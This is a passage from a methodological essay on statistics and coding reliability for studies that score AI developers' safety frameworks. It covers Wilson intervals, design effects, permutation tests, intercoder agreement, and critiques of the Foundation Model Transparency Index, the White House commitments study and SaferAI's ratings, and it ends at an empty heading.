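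Alexander therefore asks what wider group the conclusion is meant to cover. In an election with full turnout, the winner's share of the vote needs no interval, because the election is only about those votes. The share of women among patients in a national cancer registry might need one if the researcher is drawing conclusions about future patients. Alexander found 13 studies of whole populations that reported intervals or p-values in their abstracts, and only two mentioned a wider group. Gelman, in *Instructors are trying their best but they are busy*, makes a similar distinction. He is willing to estimate the underlying cancer death rate of a county with complete records, but he can't find any sensible meaning for an interval around the share of the world's 193 countries that are democracies.

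"Nine of the twelve current frameworks have vague halting conditions" has no sampling error because it counts every current framework, though the coders may have made mistakes. "Developers tend to write vague halting conditions" is a claim about the process that produces frameworks, so it also covers a thirteenth developer or next year's revisions. An interval is defensible for that claim if the researcher can argue that the same process will produce future frameworks. New laws such as California's make this less certain because they give developers legal reasons to change how they write. It is best to report the count first and to give an interval only with a statement of what it covers.

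### An interval for nine of twelve

The usual textbook interval, called the Wald interval, is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If nine of twelve frameworks are vague, it runs from 0.505 to 0.995. If eleven are vague, its upper limit is 1.07, which is impossible because a share can't exceed 1. If all twelve are vague, it shrinks to a single point, which would wrongly mean that twelve frameworks are enough to prove every future one will be vague.

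The Wilson interval avoids these problems. It contains every underlying rate that could plausibly have produced the observed share, meaning every rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from that share. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of frameworks and *z* = 1.96, its limits are:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For nine of twelve, *p* is 0.75 and *z*²/2*n* is 0.160, which add up to 0.910. The square root is 0.149, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives 0.293. The denominator is 1.320. The limits are therefore (0.910 − 0.293)/1.320 = 0.47 and (0.910 + 0.293)/1.320 = 0.91.

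If nine of twelve frameworks are vague, the process that produced them might still produce vague ones slightly less than half the time. If all twelve are vague, the Wilson interval for that rate is 0.76 to 1.

The interval also shows that a change in the count may be weak evidence of a change in the process. If six of the same twelve developers had vague conditions a year earlier, the Wilson interval for that year is 0.25 to 0.75, which overlaps heavily with the later one. The number of vague frameworks did rise by three, but it is uncertain whether developers in general are becoming vaguer.

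### Why 240 commitments are not 240 cases

Coding commitments instead of whole frameworks seems to solve the problem of small numbers. Twelve frameworks with 20 commitments each would give the researcher 240 units. If 60 percent of those were vague, the Wilson interval would be fairly narrow, from 0.54 to 0.66.

This calculation treats the 240 commitments as independent, but the same team usually wrote all 20 of a developer's commitments and probably reused phrases. Someone who has read ten of them can partly predict the other ten, so those ten add less information than ten from a different developer would. Hirschauer and colleagues quote a textbook example in which two residents of the same nursing home reveal less about nursing homes in general than two residents of different homes.

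Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. For clusters of equal size:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of commitments per framework, and ρ measures how alike the commitments within a framework are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than commitments from different frameworks, and 1 if all the commitments in each framework have the same code. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 240 commitments carry as much information as 240/4.8 = 50 independent ones.

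| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Interval for a vague share of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 240 | 0.54 to 0.66 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 123 | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 50 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 23 | 0.40 to 0.77 |
| 1 | 20 | 12 | 0.33 to 0.82 |

Even a ρ of 0.05, which would be hard to notice by reading, halves the effective sample. Researchers can estimate ρ only roughly from twelve frameworks. The formula also understates the loss when some frameworks are much longer than others. A simpler approach is to calculate the vague share for each developer and analyze those twelve numbers. This also stops the longest frameworks from dominating the result.

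Pooling versions creates the same problem. Nine of the 31 labeled versions in Zhu's corpus are Anthropic's, so an average over all versions would count one company's drafting habits nine times.

Coders can create dependence too. Berk and Freedman simulated probation officers who had a 50 percent chance of citing an offender if they had just cited the previous one, and a 10 percent chance otherwise. For 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value was 0.058. In a second simulation, officers compared each case with one of the previous four, chosen at random. The correct standard error rose to 0.062, but few researchers would have noticed the problem because the correlation between neighboring cases was only about 0.12. Coders who work through a framework in order, and come to expect vague commitments, may behave like these officers. Shuffling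 the commitments reduces this effect, though coders then need easy access to the surrounding text.

### Comparing small groups of developers

Researchers often want to compare two groups of developers. Suppose three of eight developers had outsiders review drafts of their frameworks. The vague shares are 30, 35 and 45 percent for the reviewed frameworks and 40, 50, 55, 60 and 65 percent for the other five. The averages are 37 and 54 percent, a gap of 17 points.

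An exact permutation test calculates how often a gap at least this large would arise if review had nothing to do with vagueness. In that case, the label "reviewed" would be equally likely to belong to any three of the eight developers. There are 56 ways to choose three from eight, and the researcher calculates the gap for each. Only two give a gap of at least 17 points in the same direction. These are the real arrangement and the one that labels the developers with 30, 35 and 40 percent as reviewed. The one-sided p-value is therefore 2/56, or 0.036. Two more arrangements give an equally large gap in the opposite direction, so the two-sided p-value is 4/56, or 0.071.

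The one-sided p-value can never be below 1/56, or about 0.018, even if the reviewed developers have the three lowest shares, because the real arrangement always counts. No difference between these groups, however large, could meet a 1 percent standard. Researchers can calculate this limit before they code anything.

| Group sizes | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
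| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.050 |
| 3 and 5 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 1 and 11 | 12 | 0.083 |
| 6 and 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

A comparison of one developer with the other eleven can never reach significance at the 5 percent level, as the third row shows. A researcher can still describe how that developer differs, but the test adds no evidence.

Permutation tests suit complete populations because they don't require the developers to be a sample. They do require the labels to be interchangeable if there is no real effect, and two reviewed developers that copied the same template aren't really separate cases. The researcher must also shuffle labels among developers, because shuffling them among commitments would again treat 20 sentences by one company as 20 independent cases. A low p-value would not show that review makes frameworks clearer, because careful companies may be more likely both to ask for review and to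 write precisely. Zhu uses this test on eight revisions, also split three and five, to compare two ways in which developers announce their changes.

Leaving out each developer in turn and recalculating also shows whether a result depends on a single developer. In the invented example, the gap then varies from 14 to 21.5 points, so no single developer explains it. Zhu does the same for the share of material changes that weaken a commitment, which is 75 percent overall and stays between 67 and 78 percent whichever developer is left out. This range is not a confidence interval, and the check cannot detect a mistake that affects every developer, such as a badly written coding rule. If a finding disappears when one developer is left out, the researcher should present it as a finding about that developer.

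### How coding error shrinks differences

All these calculations assume that the codes are correct. Suppose that 60 percent of developer A's passages and 40 percent of developer B's are truly vague, and that coders classify both vague and specific passages correctly 80 percent of the time. For A, they will correctly mark 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48 of the passages as vague and wrongly mark another 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08, for a total of 0.56. For B, the total is 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.44. The measured difference is therefore 12 points, although the true difference is 20.

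More generally, if coders recognize a share *s* of vague passages and a share *t* of specific ones, they multiply the true difference by *s* + *t* − 1. Here that factor is 0.6. A researcher would need about 2.8 times as many independent passages to detect the smaller gap as reliably as the true one. Anyone who knows *s* and *t* can reverse the error:

true share = (observed share − (1 − *t*)) / (*s* + *t* − 1)

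For developer A, this gives (0.56 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.60. Estimating *s* and *t* requires passages with known correct codes. Researchers can write some test passages whose codes follow clearly from the codebook, but real borderline passages will be harder to code, so the estimated accuracy will probably be too high.

Coding errors can also create false differences between developers. Suppose half of each developer's passages are vague, but a different person codes each developer. The first coder correctly identifies 90 percent of vague passages and 70 percent of specific ones, and the second coder's rates are reversed. The first will report that 60 percent of the passages are vague, and the second 40 percent. The developers will appear to differ by 20 percentage points even though their passages are equally often vague. Each coder should therefore code passages from every developer, ideally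 with the company names removed.

Research on election manifestos shows that such errors occur in practice. The Comparative Manifesto Project assigns statements in party manifestos to policy categories, and political scientists use the results to track party positions over time. Mikhaylov, Laver and Benoit (2012), in *Coder reliability and misclassification in the human coding of party manifestos*, point out that nearly every manifesto had been coded only once, by a single coder. They had trained coders code test documents, compared the results with the project's own codes, and concluded that misclassification was a serious problem throughout the data. The project has many more categories than a codebook for vagueness would need, so its error rates don't directly apply to one. But training alone didn't make its codes reliable, and users can't detect the errors in a data set with only one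 code per statement.

Researchers commonly improve their coding until agreement reaches some threshold, settle the remaining disagreements arbitrarily, and then ignore them. *The Unreliability of Measures of Intercoder Reliability* (Grimmer, King and Superti, 2015) shows that this can severely bias the results. A simple safeguard is to repeat the main analysis with each coder's original codes. If nine frameworks count as vague under one coder's codes and seven under the other's, readers should see both numbers.

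### How certain is alpha?

An estimate of agreement is itself uncertain if coders have double-coded only some of the units. No standard formula gives the margin of error for Krippendorff's alpha, so researchers use the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. For 40 double-coded commitments, it works like this:

1. Draw 40 commitments at random from the 40, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
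2. Calculate alpha for this new set.
3. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is the 95 percent interval.

In the earlier example with 20 "vague" and 20 "precise" codes from each coder, alpha was 0.70. The bootstrap interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.90, so the true value could be well below Krippendorff's lower limit of 0.667 or well above his upper limit of 0.800.

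Each bootstrap draw has to include every code that a commitment received. If three coders mark a commitment as vague, vague and precise, one dissent creates two mismatched pairs. Krippendorff (2006), in *Bootstrapping Distributions for Krippendorff's Alpha*, proposed drawing pairs separately and keeping the expected disagreement fixed because it is usually more stable. Drawing pairs separately treats the two mismatches as unrelated, which can make the interval too narrow.

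Zapf and colleagues tested both methods in simulations where they knew the true agreement. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of 81 combinations of units (50, 100 or 200), raters (three, five or ten), categories (two, three or five) and agreement (three levels). They counted how often the interval contained the true value, which a 95 percent interval should do 95 percent of the time. Drawing whole units came close to 95 percent. Krippendorff's method, which they tried only with 100 units, typically reached about 60 percent. The conventional formula for Fleiss's K also did badly in most cases, even with 1,000 units.

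These simulations didn't include two coders, the most common arrangement in small studies. With two coders, each unit contains only one pair, so drawing pairs is the same as drawing units, and the gap between the methods is probably smaller. But the whole-unit intervals did worse with three raters than with five or ten, so they may be somewhat too narrow with two. Zapf and colleagues also didn't simulate categories of very unequal size. In the earlier skewed example, the two coders agreed on "precise" for only one commitment. That commitment is missing from about 36 percent of bootstrap samples, and without it alpha falls to around zero.

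The bootstrap also assumes that units are independent. If coders disagree mainly about one oddly written framework, resampling individual commitments will make the estimate of alpha look more certain than it is. Researchers can resample whole frameworks instead, although twelve frameworks are barely enough for a trustworthy interval.

The bootstrap can't measure uncertainty when agreement is perfect. If two coders agree on all 20 units, every bootstrap sample has perfect agreement too, and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Krippendorff lists this among the cases where the method doesn't apply. A Wilson interval for the raw agreement better reflects the uncertainty, since 20 matches out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 84 percent.

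### How many units to double-code

The number of units needed depends on how precisely the researcher needs to know alpha. If the codes are evenly split and alpha is about 0.70, 50 independent units give a margin of about ±0.20, 100 give ±0.14 and 200 give ±0.10. Clustered or unevenly split codes require more units. If only a tenth of the commitments are precise, a random sample of 50 will contain about five precise ones, which is too few to show whether coders can recognize them.

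Real studies have margins of this size. In a case study by Zapf and colleagues, four pathologists classified 50 breast cancer biopsies, and alpha for one two-category measure was 0.66, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.80. In one of Zhu's checks, a language model recoded a sample of 50 changes, but only 33 of them involved the most difficult choice. Alpha on those 33 was 0.59, with an interval of 0.30 to 0.82, which ranges from nearly useless coding to good coding.

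With twelve frameworks, it is better to have two people code every commitment than to have the second person code only a sample, as a study of thousands of documents must. At two minutes per commitment, coding all 240 commitments a second time takes eight hours, so sampling would save little time.

Full double-coding also improves the codes themselves. If coders disagree on 15 percent of units and double-code only 50 of the 240, they will miss about 28 disagreements among the other 190. Resolving some of those could easily change a developer's rank from fourth to seventh. Two complete sets of codes also let the researcher calculate agreement for each developer and see whether one coder is consistently harsher on a particular developer.

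Once two people have coded every commitment, the researcher knows exactly how much they agreed on this set of texts. The researcher then needs an interval for alpha only to claim that the codebook will work equally well on future frameworks. Two coders can still make the same mistake, so test passages with known answers remain useful.

A researcher who also wants to code every old version may have well over a thousand commitments and not enough time to double-code them all. In that case, the researcher should double-code the current frameworks first, then a random sample from each older version, for a total of at least 200 commitments. The sample should include every developer, because good agreement between coders on Anthropic's long policies is weak evidence that they would agree on Naver's summary page.

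## Scorecards built from yes-or-no indicators

One way to help coders agree is to give them only two answers to choose from. Researchers who score AI developers often break a broad question into narrow yes-or-no questions, called indicators. They search for evidence on each indicator, score it 1 for yes or 0 for no, and add up the scores.

Suppose two coders rate, from 0 to 100, how clearly a developer explains when it will stop deploying a dangerous model. One may say 40 and the other 65, and neither can easily explain the difference. The researcher could instead ask separately whether the framework names a test, gives the score that would stop deployment, names who decides, sets a deadline, and states what must change before deployment resumes. The coders will probably agree on most of these, and when they don't, they will know which passage they disagree about.

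Coders agree more often on yes-or-no indicators partly by chance, because random guesses match half the time with two answers but a fifth of the time with five. The method also discards differences of degree. A framework that stops deployment at "60 percent on the test" and one that stops it at "roughly 60 percent" would probably both get a 1 for giving a score. One that stops it at "a substantially higher score" might get a 0, the same as a framework without any threshold. Adding up the answers counts every indicator equally unless the researcher chooses weights.

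### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that other developers can adapt to many uses. It uses 100 yes-or-no indicators meant to be "concrete, specific, and decidable," such as whether a developer discloses the size of its model. The indicators cover the resources used to build the model, the model itself, and its use after release. A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies for its flagship model. The first edition scored ten companies, and the highest score was 54.

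Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, describe how the third edition worked:

1. The team rewrote the indicators. Each has a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure.
2. It asked 23 developers to report on all 100 indicators. Seven did, and the team compiled reports for six others from public documents.
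3. Two team members independently scored every indicator for every company, which made 1,300 pairs of scores. They disagreed on 138 and settled these by discussion.
4. The team sent each company its scores and the reasons for them, and gave it a week to make an initial response.
5. The team revised the scores and published them with the reports.

In this method, a 0 can mean that the searchers missed something. For the six companies without their own reports, the team also had an AI agent search for evidence. On average, the agent found information that the human searchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and the humans found information that the agent had missed for eight. Not all of this information would have changed a score, and experts had to remove irrelevant results. Coders who score only safety frameworks are less likely to miss evidence, because they can read each document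 from beginning to end.

### Agreement in the three editions

Wan and colleagues give the raw agreement for every edition. For 2023, it was 0.852, and kappa was about 0.67. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives (0.852 − 0.67)/(1 − 0.67) = 0.55. Two scorers would agree by chance about 55% of the time if each awarded about a third of the points, which fits the final average of 37 out of 100.

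The same reasoning gives rough values of kappa for the later editions. The estimates below assume that both scorers awarded points equally often. They use the final average score for 2024 and the average before the companies responded for 2025, which was about 31.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Reports prepared by | the team | the companies | 7 companies, and the team for 6 others |
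| Average final score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Raw agreement | 85.2% | 85.3% | 89.4% |
| Chance agreement | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Kappa | 0.67 | about 0.70 | about 0.75 |

The improvement in 2025 seems real, since chance agreement rose only slightly. Stricter definitions probably helped. An older indicator gave companies a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Companies now have to list the capabilities they specifically optimized for in the later stages of training, which gives scorers less room to disagree.

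Improving the definitions made scores harder to compare over time. Only nine indicators stayed the same, and 55 were entirely new. The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, partly because the indicators were stricter and the set of companies was different. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse, which suggests that disclosure also declined, although the stricter indicators affected those companies too.

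These are overall figures, and the 138 disagreements in 2025 could easily be concentrated on a few difficult indicators. Each indicator has only 13 pairs of scores, too few for a useful kappa, but listing the number of disagreements for each would show whether they are concentrated this way.

### Letting companies respond

Companies can often see mistakes that outsiders cannot. In 2023 all ten companies replied to their scores, and eight contested some of them. In 2025 companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each. The average score rose by 9.71 points, a large change given that the final average was 41. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

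A company's response can raise its score in several ways. The company may point to a published document that the scorers overlooked, which corrects an error. It may publish something new, which makes it more transparent but also changes what the scorers are measuring. Or it may persuade the scorers to read a borderline disclosure generously. Wan and colleagues don't break down the 9.71 points this way, and they add that a few changes came from making the scoring more consistent across companies.

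Even when every objection is correct, the process can push scores too high, because companies have little reason to contest a 1. Suppose a company satisfies 40 of 100 indicators, and the scorers are wrong about 10 percent of the satisfied indicators and 10 percent of the unsatisfied ones. They will miss four points the company deserves and award six it doesn't, for a total of 42. If the company wins back the four and doesn't mention the six, its score rises to 46. A company with the same practices that ignores the email stays at 42, which is closer to the correct score of 40.

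In 2025, companies that prepared their own reports scored about twice as high as companies whose reports the team prepared. Wan and colleagues checked six indicators that depend on public material, such as released code or terms of use, which the team could have found without help. Companies that prepared their own reports satisfied 4.6 of the six on average, and the others satisfied 3.5, so the others seem to be less open in general. But the gap is much smaller on these six than on the whole index, so much of the overall gap probably comes from information that companies disclosed for the first time in their reports.

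Rewarding companies that respond is reasonable for an index meant to encourage disclosure, but a study of wording needs stricter rules. Coders should let a developer point to a passage they missed, but not explain what a passage was supposed to mean. If a competent reader needs the explanation, the passage is probably vague or underspecified. Researchers should also publish the scores from before and after the responses, and ask someone outside the company to challenge a sample of the 1s.

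### Where a vague disclosure falls

A yes-or-no indicator reflects vagueness only when a disclosure is vague enough to change the score. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its model on 768 NVIDIA A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPUv4 chips. For a newer model in 2025, it wrote that it had used "about 1,500 processors" of three types, with "roughly a 60:40 split" between NVIDIA and Google. The second disclosure is less precise, but AI21 Labs' score on the indicator didn't change.

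The index did record a loss of precision by Meta. The company had disclosed using 16,000 chips of a named type, but later disclosed the type and the total hours of computation, not the number of chips. Wan and colleagues treat this as a regression because the indicator requires both type and amount. Meta omitted a required detail, while AI21 Labs only made one vaguer. Indicators of this kind are usually better at catching underspecification than vagueness.

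The indicator on risk thresholds is the closest to the subject of safety frameworks, and seven of the 13 companies satisfied it in 2025. Wan and colleagues define these as thresholds that determine when a developer considers a risk unacceptably high, moderately high, or low enough for normal use. Their summary of the indicator doesn't mention a measurable condition. A developer might therefore earn the point by promising to withhold any model that poses "severe" risk, even though readers could disagree about which models that covers.

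A 1 doesn't always mean the information is public, either. Since 2025, a company can earn some points by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used. The rule is fair to the developer, but anyone counting 1s as precise answers would have to remove such cases.

### The White House commitments

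Unlike the index team, which could write its own questions, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had to work with the White House's wording in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies signed eight voluntary commitments on subjects such as testing, information sharing and the security of model weights. The three-page White House document that set out the commitments doesn't specify how much a company must do to keep them.

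Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the document, and searched material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score, and the whole team discussed disagreements. A company received a 1 only if its public documents showed that it had done what the excerpt describes. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was 53.3 percent, although the abstract of the shorter conference version gives 54.

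Quoting the commitments keeps the indicators faithful to the source but preserves its vagueness. One commitment includes "protecting children," which could mean many things. To score this as yes or no, the researchers looked for work against child sexual abuse material, such as a partnership with the nonprofit Thorn. Eleven companies earned the point, including Meta, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They had decided to credit constructive steps even when a company also did something that contradicted them.

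The scorers read another excerpt much more strictly. The companies had promised to help citizens understand "the nature, capabilities, limitations, and impact of the technology." The scorers required a sustained educational program that covered all four subjects, and no company passed. Microsoft and OpenAI had launched a $2 million fund for AI education, but OpenAI got no point for it because the fund's description mentioned only capabilities. Both readings are defensible, but one vague promise had a pass rate of 69 percent and the other had a pass rate of zero partly because of how the scorers interpreted the wording.

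The scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6 percent. Wang and colleagues call this "substantial agreement," but Landis and Koch meant that label for kappa, and the paper reports only the raw rate. With two possible answers, Scott's pi assumes chance agreement of at least 0.50, so pi cannot exceed (0.756 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.51, which would count as "moderate." Kappa would be close to this unless one scorer was much stricter than the other. If the two were equally accurate and their errors were independent, each was right about 86 percent of the time and misjudged about four of a company's 30 indicators.

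The final scores are probably more reliable than the initial ones, since the team discussed all 117 disagreements. Wang and colleagues developed their scoring criteria while they were scoring, so some disagreements may come from unfinished rules, but they name the ambiguity of the commitments as a core source. The comparison with the index supports this explanation. Its scorers, who wrote their own questions, agreed on 85 to 89 percent of pairs, compared with 76 percent for the scorers who inherited the government's wording. This evidence is only suggestive, since the two projects differ in other ways.

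### One indicator from text to score

The companies promised to limit "access to model weights to those whose job function requires it." This is one of the more precise excerpts, since an auditor with a list of who had access could largely check whether they kept the promise. Outsiders don't have that list, so Wang and colleagues needed a rule about public evidence. They required access controls specific to model weights and did not count limits on access to data or code. Their published reasons show how they applied the rule.

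| Company | Evidence, as the scorers summarized it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An internal service controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights | 1 |
| Microsoft | Strong access controls on its AI technology, with a log of requests | 1 |
| Anthropic | Access-management tools, but no specific statement about weights | 0 |
| Inflection | Restricted access to data and code | 0 |
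| Adobe | Nothing relevant found | 0 |
| Palantir | Not a developer of frontier models, so given the point by default | 1 |

Google also received a 1 and the other nine companies a 0, so the pass rate was four out of sixteen, or 25 percent.

OpenAI and Inflection are easy cases. Microsoft and Anthropic are harder to tell apart, because neither summary describes a control that applies specifically to weights. Microsoft's original document may contain something the summary leaves out, but based on the published reasons, the two companies could have received the same score. Anthropic satisfied 24 indicators and OpenAI 25, so this point would have tied Anthropic with OpenAI for first place.

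Anthropic and Adobe received the same score of 0, although Anthropic's answer was unspecific and Adobe gave none. A study of vagueness could separate them with one indicator for whether the company addresses the subject and another for whether its answer is specific enough to check. Anthropic would then get a 1 and a 0, and Adobe two 0s. Wang and colleagues point out that researchers can combine small binary indicators into more complex scores. Their published reasons would let others recode the results.

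Wang and colleagues give the average for the whole commitment on model weight security as 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Palantir's default points explain the difference. The commitment has three indicators, so sixteen companies could earn 48 points. They earned 11, including three that Palantir received by default. Counting all 11 gives 22.9 percent, and replacing Palantir's three points with zeros gives 16.7 percent. Leaving Palantir out gives 8 out of 45, or 17.8 percent, which is the most sensible figure because the indicators don't apply to Palantir. All three figures are low, but they reflect only what companies had made public. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed measures against theft of model weights, and they attribute the improvement partly to new disclosures that companies made for the index.

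Default points have a larger effect on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, where the average score was 92 percent. Eight companies received all four points because their main models don't produce audio or images. Removing the default points on both commitments would lower the study's overall average from 53 to about 50 percent. The study could have avoided the problem by using a "not applicable" code and leaving those items out of both the points earned and the points available.

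The overall ranking also depends on how the researcher adds up the points. If every indicator counts equally, public reporting, which has seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as third-party reporting of weaknesses, which has two. Google then comes third with 77 percent and Microsoft fourth with 73 percent. If each of the eight commitments counts equally instead, Microsoft moves ahead of Google, with 74 percent to 72 percent.

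## Scorecards built from graded scales and expert panels

Graded scales keep the differences of degree that yes-or-no indicators discard. In return, scorers have to judge quality, and they may disagree about it.

Before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues rapidly reviewed companies' statements on their safety policies. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence hosts the review. According to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the reviewers evaluated each statement against 42 practices that the British government had proposed. A list like this is good for finding gaps, but Alaga and colleagues wanted graders to make harder judgments, such as whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it.

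The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Graders use 21 indicators as prompts. To grade credibility, for example, they ask whether the framework has a clear causal path from its measures to lower risk, whether empirical evidence supports that path, and whether relevant experts agree.

Alaga and colleagues suggest three ways to apply the rubric. Outside researchers could fill in a survey, or an auditor could grade a framework with access to confidential information and key staff. A group could also run a Delphi study, in which participants grade the frameworks, discuss their reasons at a workshop, and may then change their grades. A Delphi study has an advantage for measurement because its first round produces the independent grades needed to calculate an agreement coefficient.

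The 2024 paper proposes the rubric but doesn't grade any company. It also lists three limitations: many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, graders may struggle to tell six grades apart, and the criteria are unweighted although they probably aren't equally important. Anyone who uses a graded scale has to deal with all three problems.

### SaferAI's seven-step scale

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from a proposal that adapts risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power for AI. The standard is deliberately high, so a low mark may mean only that a young industry lacks a practice that older ones took decades to develop.

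Each mark is one of seven percentages.

| Mark | Meaning, in brief |
|---|---|
| 0% | Not mentioned |
| 10% | Barely acknowledged |
| 25% | Partially addressed, with sparse details |
| 50% | Moderately addressed, with important gaps |
| 75% | Well addressed, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Excellent and comprehensive |
| 100% | Highest possible standard |

The steps are smaller at the ends because the team cared more about separating silence from a bare mention than about fine distinctions in the middle. But the scale is itself vague. Competent scorers could disagree about when details stop being "sparse" or when a gap becomes "minor," and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25 and 50 is not always sharp. Several of the full descriptions also refer to how thorough the implementation appears, although the team read only the frameworks. A scorer must therefore decide how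 to score a detailed promise that the company may not have begun to carry out.

Discretionary language earns a lower mark than a firm commitment, but Stelling and colleagues set no fixed deduction for it. On the criterion for pausing development, OpenAI and xAI both received 50. OpenAI commits to "halt further development" at its highest capability threshold but doesn't address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable," wording the team calls heavily hedged. Because a single mark reflects both how firm a promise is and how much it covers, a firm but incomplete promise can score the same as one that barely binds the company.

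### One criterion from quotation to score

Criterion 2.1.1.1 measures whether a framework defines, at least in words, the maximum risk the company will accept in each risk domain. The definition can be a described scenario, a number of deaths or a sum of money.

| Developer | What the scorers found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Outcomes to prevent in each domain, such as "widespread economic damage" from scams | 75% |
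| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from misuse, but nothing for loss of control | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | "Heightened risk of severe harm," without a definition, and no tolerance for misalignment | 10% |

Google DeepMind's low mark is easy to defend because the company leaves "severe harm" undefined and says it doesn't attach explicit risk acceptance criteria to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Meta ranks above xAI because it covers more domains, as the criterion requires. But readers could dispute when economic damage becomes "widespread," and xAI's figures are much more precise, so a ranking by vagueness should reverse their order.

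The checklist has no rule for giving Meta 75 rather than 50 or 90. A reader can confirm that the quotation is real and relevant, but the scorer chooses the number by judgment.

The weights then determine how much the mark matters. The criterion makes up a third of the group on defining risk tolerance. That group makes up 80 percent of the part on setting a tolerance, which makes up 35 percent of risk analysis, which makes up a quarter of the total. Its share of the overall score is therefore:

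1/3 × 0.80 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.023

Meta's 65-point lead over Google DeepMind on this criterion amounts to about 1.5 points in the overall score. Meta finished with 21 percent and Google DeepMind with 20. If the scorer had placed Meta one step lower, at 50, and Google DeepMind one step higher, at 25, Google DeepMind would have finished slightly ahead.

### Results and the composite score

Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. OpenAI came second with 33 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best provision from any of the twelve companies.

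| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Composite of best provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The composite helps answer companies that call stronger commitments impractical, because a competitor has already published each commitment in it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest mark went to a company outside the leading developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Stelling and colleagues caution that these other companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

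The composite is probably somewhat too high, because the best of twelve marks is more likely than the others to have been scored too generously. Suppose all twelve companies deserve 25 on a criterion, but the scorer has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly giving each one 50. The chance that at least one company receives 50 is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 percent, and the composite would then count 50 as the industry's best practice. The median is much less sensitive to such errors.

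### Who gave the marks

One researcher initially scored risk identification, analysis and treatment, and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. The account includes no agreement coefficient.

A coefficient based on the review would have meant little anyway, because the reviewers checked existing marks instead of giving their own. People who see a plausible 50 with a written justification will often accept it, even if they would have given 25 themselves. The team could have measured agreement by having a reviewer score a random 100 of the 780 pairs before seeing the first marks. Ordinal alpha would suit the seven-step scale.

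Having one person score every company within a dimension protects comparisons between companies, but not between dimensions. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the composite is highest for governance because companies can borrow established practices such as risk committees and internal audit from other industries. This is plausible, but a different person scored governance, and part of the gap could be because that person was more willing to award 75 or 90.

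SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third with 24 percent, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Stelling and colleagues disclose this role several times. Even fair scorers could produce this result, because a framework written with SaferAI's help is likely to address the subjects SaferAI considers important, which earn points under the criteria. Without G42, the median stays at 18 percent and the composite falls by about 1.5 points, mostly because no other company earned more than 25 for having a risk committee at management level. The main findings therefore hold, but it would be unwise to rely on G42's own rank.

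Some of the scores are also for texts that developers have since replaced. Anthropic's, for example, is for version 2.2 of its policy. SaferAI updated its assessment in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), so the figures in the paper are best read as a record of the earlier texts.

### A panel that grades by letter

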